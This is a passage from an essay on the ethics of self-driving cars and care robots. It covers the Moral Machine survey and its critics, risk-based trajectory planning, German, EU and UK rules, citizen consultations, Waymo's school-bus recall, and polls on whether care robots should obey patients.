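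The dilemma also depends on there being ten pedestrians rather than one. In the Tunnel Problem, one person dies either way, so a town where every car swerved would have as many deaths as a town where none did. The rule would only change who is in danger, which matters most to people who walk a lot and rarely ride in cars.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied what people worldwide expected of these cars. The votes that Noothigattu and colleagues averaged came from their website, which opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. It collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

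Visitors saw 13 crashes per session, each with two possible groups of victims, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenes varied nine things:

- whether the victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few;
- their sex, age, fitness and social status;
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally;
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Because the scenes varied several of these at once and partly at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on average. For example, a group survived 49 percentage points more often when it was young than when it was old, as would happen if the young survived about three times in four and the old about one time in four. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and to save more lives. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course rather than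 swerve.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers. The "Western" cluster included North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster included Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

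*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* reuses the data for robots in less deadly dilemmas and gives scores for four countries. Each preference is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 marks the country with the weakest preference among 117 and 1 marks the country with the strongest.

| Preference for sparing... | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
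| the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) means that visitors from Japan had the weakest preference for saving more people, though they may still have preferred to do so. If all the countries had similar preferences, the scale makes small differences look large.

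The visitors were not typical of their countries. Among the half a million who described themselves, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Awad and colleagues found that none of the six characteristics they examined, including age, sex and income, reversed any of the nine preferences, including the one for sparing the young. They also argued that the sample resembled the people likely to adopt self-driving cars first. That makes it more useful for predicting sales than for learning what pedestrians will accept. They did not present the results as final, and hoped that governments would hold inclusive consultations of their own.

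### Crashes with unknown outcomes

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, but in a real crash a car's software has to estimate whether the shape ahead is a child, how far the car will slide, and whether the passenger will survive hitting the wall. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the certainty was unrealistic but said they needed it to keep the study manageable. Van Wynsberghe, the critic of artificial moral agents, told Scientific American that this was a "fatal shortcoming". Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found the scenes barely plausible because they require a car to lose its brakes at high speed in an area full of pedestrians.

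Lin defended the experiment by arguing that scientists often simplify a problem to study one part of it. Such dilemmas do occasionally happen. In 2014 a truck driver whose brakes had failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He steered into the café and killed a bartender, though he could hardly have known beforehand who would die there.

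Both sides have a point. The experiment can show that people care about how many people die and how old they are when everything else is fixed. But an engineer can't use it to decide what a car should do if going straight has a 30% chance of killing a child and swerving has a 60% chance of killing the passenger. Nobody asked the visitors about odds, and someone who would give her life for a child's might reasonably refuse to take a 60% risk of death to spare the child a 30% risk.

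Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, wanted researchers to use driving simulators and virtual reality, so that participants would feel more involved in their choices. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* also recommends such experiments as a more realistic guide for engineers. They may well produce more natural reactions, though a headset does not remove the difficulty if its software still offers two certain deaths. (Lin thought the real problem arises many times a day in ordinary driving, which the next section takes up.)

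### The missing third answer

The Moral Machine also had no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) added one in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Half had to choose between groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For instance, 87.7% would save women rather than men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women. Most also did so for age, fitness and status, but they still wanted cars to save more people rather than fewer.

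In a further study, 993 people chose between two cars. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also used people's age, sex and status. Nearly 90% wanted the first car on the road.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording, because the first two options referred to killing someone while the third used only the phrase "treat equally". They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in another study, where support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

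Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making their 13 decisions, used sliders to say how much each factor should count. They could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups alike. Most visitors still leaned towards the young and towards people crossing legally. On sex and fitness, the most common answer was equality. The slider answers clearly contradicted the earlier decisions only on social status, where visitors had spared executives over homeless people in the crashes but then asked for equal treatment.

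This is good evidence that the missing button does not fully explain the preference for the young. But it is weaker than one might expect from the number of users, because each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference. Visitors who had just spared several children saw a slider already set towards children, and some probably left it near there.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) pointed out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that treats people equally by ignoring their sex or age still needs a rule for where to steer. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between groups from one crash to the next. All of these rules are impartial, but who dies can depend on which one the car follows.

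Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas, each offering one of the three rules as the impartial option. Participants chose that option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. ORI's readers had also preferred braking to letting a random number decide. But staying on course can have terrible results. A car about to hit a mother and child would kill both by staying on course, even if it could save either one by swerving. Paulo and colleagues suggested that the car should save as many people as it can and use chance only to choose between the mother and the child.

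Age was again the exception. People took the impartial option in 90% of the dilemmas about sex and 74% of those about status, but only 41% of those about age. Bigman and Gray's participants had supported treating young and old equally at rates of 77% or 61%, depending on the study. So it seems fairly safe to say that people do not want cars to consider sex or wealth, but their answers about whether a car should prefer a child to a pensioner depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

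### Prejudice in the average

Bigman and Gray asked what would have happened if the Moral Machine had shown black and white pedestrians. Visitors' choices might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. Bigman and Gray thought the same reasoning applied to age, sex and status. Awad and colleagues' own results support them on status. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and the sliders suggest that many would reject the preference if they noticed it.

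Awad and colleagues never said that governments must obey the averages. They said that officials who depart from public opinion should expect to explain themselves, especially the first time a car kills a child in order to spare an adult. That is sensible political advice, and it is compatible with thinking that the public is wrong. (Whether a majority's preference can settle what a robot ought to do is the problem we met at the lift.)

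But other researchers can easily turn a description of people's preferences into a target for machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures language models' agreement with people by how close the models come to the Moral Machine's worldwide averages. On that measure, a model that ignored sex and status would score worse than an otherwise identical model that shared the average visitor's bias.

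The average also depends on who counts as a voter, and data can't settle which method is fairer. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every visitor equal weight, so countries where the site was popular had more influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies collective consent, instead treats each of 137 countries as one voter. That stops the largest groups of visitors from dominating, but it gives a citizen of a small country far more influence than a citizen of a large one.

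### Owner, maker or public?

Millar's question remains. Bonnefon and colleagues named the three candidates: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the government.

*Owners* could choose a setting when they buy the car or start a journey. This respects their freedom and makes somebody responsible for the choice, although Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a buyer who picks one of several programs is to blame for what it does. Owners would probably also be happier with their cars. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory experiment with 34 people, participants found a car's decision far more acceptable when it matched their own. An engineer interviewed in another study also saw some value in variety, because human drivers would each decide differently while a car's algorithm would always do the same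 thing.

If owners choose the setting, most have reason to choose the one that protects them, as the invented town shows. Even decent owners could do this, because an owner who gives up her own protection cannot make anyone else do the same. If the menu allowed it, some owners might also tell their cars to spare people of their own race. Someone would have to forbid that, and whoever decided which settings to offer would already have made much of the moral decision.

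The person at risk is also often someone other than the owner. A driverless taxi carries customers of the company that owns it, and a mother who sets her car to sacrifice her may have someone else's child in the back seat. Many owners would never change the setting, so the manufacturer would decide for them by choosing the default.

*Makers* know best what their cars can detect and do, and they have to write the program anyway. But they sell cars to passengers, not pedestrians, and they have a reputation to protect. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. One thought that saving a school bus sounded much better from a "company PR perspective", but then was no longer sure. Concern for reputation might lead to the right decision about a bus full of children, but it would do less to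 protect a homeless man at night.

The experts did not agree on an answer that the rest of us could adopt. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, and ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most. One of these would not let a car leave the road to save its passenger, because the pedestrian on the pavement "has nothing to do with it". Another compared sacrificing one person to save several with taking a healthy person's organs. Six avoided the question even when pressed, including one who said we should stop the technology if cars had to toss coins more than very rarely. Nearly all the experts worked in Western countries, so engineers worldwide may disagree even more.

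In *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) asked the same experts about cars making life-and-death decisions. Sixteen said that the real decision came from outside the car, often from its designers. One worried that it would be hard to trace who had forced a decision, such as an ethics committee or the person who wrote the code. Leaving the choice to "the maker" may therefore mean that no identifiable person makes it.

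A *public rule* is the only one of these arrangements that gives people outside the car a say, at least if they can vote. It can also stop owners from protecting themselves at everyone else's expense, and it covers taxis as well as private cars. The main argument against it is that buyers would stay away, but Bonnefon and colleagues tested a rule that would sacrifice passengers, and a public rule need not do that. It could forbid cars to consider sex, age or status, as a German ethics commission recommended in 2017, and require them to brake and stay in their lane unless they can leave it without endangering anyone else. There is no obvious reason this would frighten buyers. *Goodness behind a wheel* mentions a "hybrid" way to work out such rules, combining ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement, so that neither an online game nor a group of engineers would have to decide alone.

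I don't think a rule that the car should only brake is neutral, because in the Tunnel Problem it kills the child. Robinson and colleagues rightly insisted that braking alone is also a policy and has to be defended like any other.

The best arrangement is probably a public rule that leaves the owner a limited choice. The law would decide what a car may take into account and how much danger it may impose on others, and makers would work out how to comply. Someone travelling alone could set her car to put her in more danger to spare others, but not to put others in more danger. Millar's old driver could then have her car swerve to avoid the child, the choice that his comparison with medical consent supports best. A legislature could go further and require every car to swerve, but it would then have to tell passengers that they might die under this law to save one other person, a sacrifice that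 only 23% of Bonnefon's participants approved of.

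## Who sets the rules for a self-driving car's everyday choices?

Overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road illustrates Lin's point about ordinary driving. A car that leaves her one metre of space endangers her more than a car that leaves two. But to leave two metres, the car may have to cross the centre line, which endangers its passenger and anyone coming the other way. It could also wait behind her, which would delay the passenger. Any single pass will probably hurt no one, but a company with thousands of cars repeats the manoeuvre millions of times, so the gap it chooses will affect how many cyclists and how many passengers end up in hospital.

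Giving way involves a similar choice. A car that always waits for pedestrians may never get through a busy crossing, while one that creeps forward makes them step back. Traffic law doesn't settle every such choice, because good drivers sometimes break it, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van. In 2018 the Law Commissions, which review the law for England and Wales and for Scotland, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be allowed to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, exceed the speed limit, or edge through a crowd of pedestrians.

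### A planner that weighs risks

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described software that makes such choices explicitly, and published the code. Their planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels. A path that exposes someone to more than a set limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*, cannot be in the top level, and the car may take it only if nothing better exists.
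3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that contains any.
4. The car starts along the cheapest path, and a moment later the planner begins again.

Risk here means probability times harm, *R* = *p* × *H*. To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 (nobody is injured) to 1 (the worst possible injury) and depends largely on how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, that change is

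Δ*v* = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, she undergoes about 94% of the total change in speed and the car about 6%. The planner converts Δ*v* into harm with a formula fitted to American crash records, using separate versions for people inside vehicles and people outside them. It ignores age and sex, and it does not rank death against a lifelong disability.

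The planner then combines everyone's risks into one cost:

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

- *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to all the road users, so reducing it does the most good overall.
- *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so reducing it spreads the risk more equally.
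- *J*<sub>M</sub> depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.
- *J*<sub>R</sub> subtracts part of the risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

The weights *w* set how much each principle counts. In normal driving, the planner also penalizes discomfort and delay. If no path reaches the top level, it bases its choice only on risk.

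### Overtaking the cyclist

In an invented example, a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches. If it passes her within its lane, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.6, which gives a risk of 60 in 100,000. If it crosses the centre line, the chance of hitting her falls to 1 in 5,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.3 to each car's occupant. Staying behind her is much safer, but the operator has set a penalty of 50 for the delay. The table leaves out the worst-harm and responsibility terms.

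| Path (invented data, risks per 100,000) | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Total cost if equality has no weight | Total cost if equality has equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Cross the centre line | 12 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Stay behind (delay costs 50) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 51 | 53 |

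The car squeezes past the cyclist if the planner counts only average risk and delay, but crosses the centre line if equality is also given more than a seventh of the weight of average risk. Adding the worst-harm term would not help choose between the two ways of overtaking, because the worst outcome of each is a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist.

The penalty for delay matters even more. If the operator set it at 10 instead of 50, the car would stay behind the cyclist under either weighting. A robotaxi company earns money by completing trips, so it has a reason to prefer 50. A regulator could rule out both ways of overtaking, whatever the delay penalty, by setting the maximum acceptable risk at 25.

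The equality term can also make the planner rate a path that endangers all three people the same as squeezing past, which endangers only the cyclist. A path that exposed each person to a risk of 60 would have an average risk of 60 and no inequality, for a total of 60. With equal weights, squeezing past also totals 60. Yet endangering all three equally helps nobody, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Giving equality less weight than average risk would make the planner favour squeezing past, but the equality term would then do less to protect the cyclist.

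Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with a selfish version that considered only its own passenger and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while its passenger's risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the tests are stronger evidence of a fairer distribution of estimated risk than of fewer injuries.

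The tests left out responsibility, probably the most contentious principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The principle would give less weight to the risk to someone who runs into the road illegally, partly to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues conceded that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. It would also be unfair to hold a six-year-old to an adult's standard. Their planner never discounts a person's risk completely, but this only reduces the unfairness.

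They did not claim to know the correct weights, and wanted all road users to agree on them. A later paper, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' points of view when minimising risk.

### The German and European commissions

Germany's transport ministry set up a 14-member ethics commission in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and car industry executives. In 2017 it published 20 rules. Authorities should approve automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers, and cars must put human life before animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or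 mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The German parliament put the ban on weighing lives by personal features into its road traffic law in 2021, so manufacturers must follow it. But the ban applies to unavoidable danger, and most driving decisions come before that point. A good driver slows down near children because they may run out, and gives a frail pedestrian more time to cross. A self-driving car may also need to take age into account to avoid a collision, even though it must not do so when choosing whom to hit. Geisslinger and colleagues left age out of their planner's harm estimates. This keeps the planner from giving more weight to young people's lives, but also makes it underestimate how badly a collision would injure an 85-year-old.

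The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles published 20 recommendations in 2020. Its chair, Bonnefon, had studied the social dilemma of self-driving cars, and its rapporteur, Santoni de Sio, was one of the philosophers who defined meaningful human control. Geisslinger and colleagues explain that the group treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. It also recommended that authorities consider when a car might depart from a traffic rule. These recommendations are advisory, but the EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics.

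The German and European documents rule out some choices but don't specify how many centimetres of space a car should give a cyclist. They were written mostly by experts, who could not have calculated the distance from principles alone because it depends partly on how much delay the rest of us will accept.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with them than without them. A vehicle will have to pass a "self-driving test" by showing that it can travel safely and legally on its own. The transport secretary must consider the principles when applying the test and report on the vehicles' performance every year.

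The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the consultations behind the Act. During their four-year review, the Law Commissions asked whether self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The Commissions therefore recommended in 2022 that the law require a minister to publish the standard. Leaving the decision to a minister seems a reasonable response to disagreement, since voters can remove a minister but not a law commissioner.

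The government then proposed the "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Another call for evidence followed in 2025. Some respondents called the standard too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. Others answered that it is already higher than average driving, because the average includes impaired drivers.

The department also commissioned six workshops in three places. DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research ran them, according to the British insurance brokers' association (BIBA, 2026). Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. They found its wording ambiguous, and described a careful driver by behaviour rather than crash statistics. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

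In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles that set the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent driver. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined a way to measure one, and because it could delay the benefits and would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because small trials won't produce enough data and collision figures become available only after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons not to rely on a number before approval, but weaker reasons never to set one, since the government could add a target once thousands of cars are driving.

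The draft principles cover everyday matters such as keeping control, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and adapting to the weather. One is that self-driving vehicles should show particular consideration around children, older adults and disabled people. Another is that they should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Suppose that in the invented country with 1,000 road deaths, self-driving cars reduced deaths among people in vehicles from 700 to 400 but increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists from 300 to 400. Total deaths would fall to 800, but the cars would violate this principle.

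Under the first principle, cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. It makes no explicit exception for the broken-down van, so regulators and makers will have to decide whether a car may cross the line to pass it.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full framework should be in place by late 2027, according to the summary in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The United Nations regulation, which also compares automated vehicles with a competent and careful driver, should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

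### Who answers for the car

Britain has tried to close the responsibility gap by deciding in advance who is responsible. Under the 2024 Act, each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the company that developed it, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator will be responsible for problems during the journey. A person who can take over, called the "user-in-charge", will not face prosecution for how the car drives itself but will still have duties such as insuring it.

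Compensation is a separate matter. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim of an automated vehicle first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove which line of software caused the crash. The Act covers only vehicles the government has listed as automated, and it had listed none by June 2026, as Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, pointed out.

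This arrangement gives the company a reason to prevent accidents and the victim someone to claim against, even if nobody is morally to blame.

### What citizens said

Governments and companies have also asked members of the public to discuss these cars. In 2019 the French organisation Missions Publiques coordinated day-long debates in Europe, North America and Asia. Participants watched factual videos, talked in small groups with a facilitator, and then voted. Chng, Kong and colleagues, in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, analysed the answers of 945 people in 15 cities. They found that people in every city were optimistic, but trust and acceptance fell as the cars did more of the driving. People in all the cities trusted national governments most to lead the introduction of driverless vehicles, because governments can set standards and should protect citizens' interests.

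The debates also covered whether people wanted private self-driving cars at all, which the crash polls had not. AustriaTech's *Globaler BürgerInnen-Dialog zu Automatisierter Mobilität* (2019) reports that 169 people in five Austrian cities compared ways of organising transport. Of these, 75% found automated public transport very desirable, and only 3% found private self-driving cars very desirable. Participants elsewhere also preferred public transport, even in car-dependent Phoenix, though by smaller margins. These people would care less about a rule for how a private car should overtake than about a decision to run more buses.

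General enthusiasm varied more. In the Austrian report, 64% of participants in Singapore and 57% in Austria thought highly automated transport would be good for society, compared with 46% in the United States and 34% in France. The French participants came from Lille, where Polis' *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility* (2019) reported that 60% were looking forward to driverless transport. The 34% and 60% figures need not conflict, because people can look forward to something for themselves and still doubt that it will be good for everyone.

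In Greater Manchester, the transport authority and the charity Involve chose 57 people at random to reflect the local population. After hearing about the levels of automation, 45 were happy to use a car that helps with steering and braking. Only 33 were comfortable with a car that drives itself in traffic jams but may need the driver to take over, and only 21 with a local driverless taxi. According to Involve's *Citizens’ Conversation on Driverless Vehicles in Greater Manchester*, many who preferred less automation wanted a human who could take over in an emergency. Chng and colleagues suspected that presenting automation as a series of levels makes the higher ones seem more difficult and dangerous. But a car that relies on a distracted driver to take over at short notice may well be more dangerous than one that never needs a driver.

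ORI's readers seem to have noticed this problem in 2014, when ORI asked them whether a drunk or drugged adult should be able to ride alone in a self-driving car. Of the readers, 94% said yes if the car never needed human input, but 77% said no if it sometimes did.

ORI also asked who else might ride alone. In Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn’t need your input* (2014), 67% favoured allowing an older person without a licence to do so and 58% favoured allowing a legally blind person, while 52% opposed allowing a child. None of the three could legally drive, so the lack of a licence can't explain the difference. A parent may trust the car to drive her eight-year-old to school but still worry about him feeling sick or getting out at the wrong place. A blind adult would benefit greatly from travelling without having to ask for help, and the sighted majority has little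 standing to refuse that.

Empty cars worried people less than children riding alone, with 80% in favour of letting cars drive empty and 11% against. Even more people accepted a drunk passenger, which ORI thought ironic because an empty car has no passenger to injure. ORI suggested that people might want someone in the car to hold responsible, but a drunk passenger who is asleep can't control the car either. Some readers may have disliked the idea of streets full of empty cars. One reader, who apparently did, wanted empty cars to drive only if someone had ordered them. These were again self-selected readers, answering years before most of them could have tried such a car.

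### The school bus

The most detailed public record of someone correcting a self-driving car's everyday rule concerns school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus showing its stop signals while children get on or off. Waymo, a sister company of Google that operates driverless taxis, had programmed its cars to do this and also not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses.

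In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road, although the bus still had its stop arm out. Each rule was sensible by itself, but the software wrongly let the rule about obstruction override the rule about children.

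Waymo wrote the rule, and it also found the fault and chose the correction. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such incidents. An internal safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. In December, another internal board decided to declare a formal recall.

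A federal regulator and a school district both pressed Waymo over its cars' passing of stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car in Georgia. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo to explain when its cars or their remote helpers may pass a stopped school bus, and to hand over videos of the incidents. In November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, the Austin school district reported five more violations and asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo tested its software on the district's own buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless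 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

Adding a human does not always help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

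Five human drivers passed the same bus. After the November update, Waymo said its cars were already better than human drivers in such situations. That may be true of the average driver, but a careful and competent driver would have waited, so Britain's standard would be a more demanding comparison.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to check whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The law already specified what the car should do, so no opinion poll was needed. The public was relying on a regulator that could demand answers and on a school district with cameras on its buses.

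### How safe are the cars?

The safety figures the British government cited in June 2026 are impressive but not fully independent. Waymo's peer-reviewed research covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. This analysis also used Waymo's data, although the claims provide some outside check because other people file them. The Department for Transport warned that the findings concern one operator and may not apply to others, or to Britain.

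The mileage is also too small to show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. Cars that killed people twice as often as human drivers do could easily have covered that distance without a death.

Crash figures also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. None of the school bus violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so they wouldn't appear in a crash record like Waymo's. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. To judge how well the car drove, investigators need to consider its speed before the child appeared as well as how quickly it braked, because a careful driver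 might already have slowed down on seeing children near a school at drop-off time.

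## Should a care robot obey the person it cares for?

Most rules for self-driving cars protect people from the dangers of other people's journeys, but a care robot may receive an order that endangers only the person who gives it. In 2015, ORI polled people about two fictional patients who give such orders.

Emma is 68 and an alcoholic. She is too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot in her house does both. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese. A stroke has left him unable to move his right side, and his doctor wants him to eat healthily to lower the risk of another. But he tells his care robot to bring him junk food.

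### Whose robot is it?

ORI asked how often the robot should comply if the patient owned it, and how often if someone else did. The question came up at one of ORI's meetings, according to Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015). Ownership had already mattered to some readers in the car poll, who thought a car should protect its buyer.

The Open Roboethics Institute's *Results* drew on 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought a robot owned by the patient should comply at least some of the time. Fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for the patient's own robot switched to "never" for somebody else's. But when the institute asked directly whether the decision should depend on who owns the robot, respondents split evenly.

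These seemingly inconsistent answers may be compatible. Support for complying fell by more than 25 percentage points, and about half of all respondents said that ownership should matter, which is probably enough people to account for the whole fall. ORI did not report whether the people who changed their answers were the same ones who thought ownership mattered.

Some respondents may also have reacted to what ownership suggests about the robot's purpose. A robot that a hospital sent home with Emma sounds like part of her treatment, while one she bought herself sounds more like an appliance. A poll could separate ownership from purpose by describing one robot that Emma bought to help her stop drinking and another that her daughter gave her as a present with no conditions attached.

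ORI sorted the comments into three attitudes. Some people put the patient's autonomy first, often because they thought owners may do what they like with their property. Others put welfare first, an attitude ORI called "societal benefits", although the comments it quoted are mainly about what is good for the patient. The rest looked for a compromise. One suggested a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, and another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together.

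One respondent asked for robots that would "be wrong once in a while", as humans are. This surprised the members of ORI, most of whom had technical backgrounds and had assumed they should build robots to do the right thing as often as possible. Deliberate mistakes would not help Emma, but the robot will make some mistakes about her anyway, so somebody needs to be able to overrule it.

### Refusing a competent adult

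In medical ethics, an adult who understands a decision and its consequences has the *capacity* to make it, and may refuse treatment even if refusing is unwise. Drinking or eating too much against medical advice does not prove that someone lacks capacity. ORI described the robot as enabling an addiction in both cases, which makes Jack sound less able to choose than the facts about him suggest.

However, the right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to other people's help. A nurse may not force Emma to take a pill but may decline to pour her a vodka. The comparison with medicine therefore gives a robot a stronger reason to obey a patient who refuses a pill than one who demands a drink.

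Emma's dependence on the robot makes this distinction less important. If she could walk to the kitchen, she could get the drink herself when the robot refused. Since she can't, a refusal means she goes without. The robot does what her legs used to do, and few people would say her doctor should have decided where she walked.

Refusing can also be dangerous. People who drink heavily every day can have seizures, and sometimes die, if they stop suddenly. A robot that cut Emma off without medical supervision might harm her more than one that poured the drink. She may need a doctor to plan a gradual reduction, with the robot measuring out the agreed amounts.

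In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) proposed a general rule for such conflicts, which is that a robot should give reasons whenever it refuses an order, and the user should be able to override the refusal if the danger is only to her. They argued that she should not be able to override it if the danger is to other people, because they have not agreed to the risk. They counted a robot's refusal to bring an alcoholic a beer among those that a person could most acceptably override.

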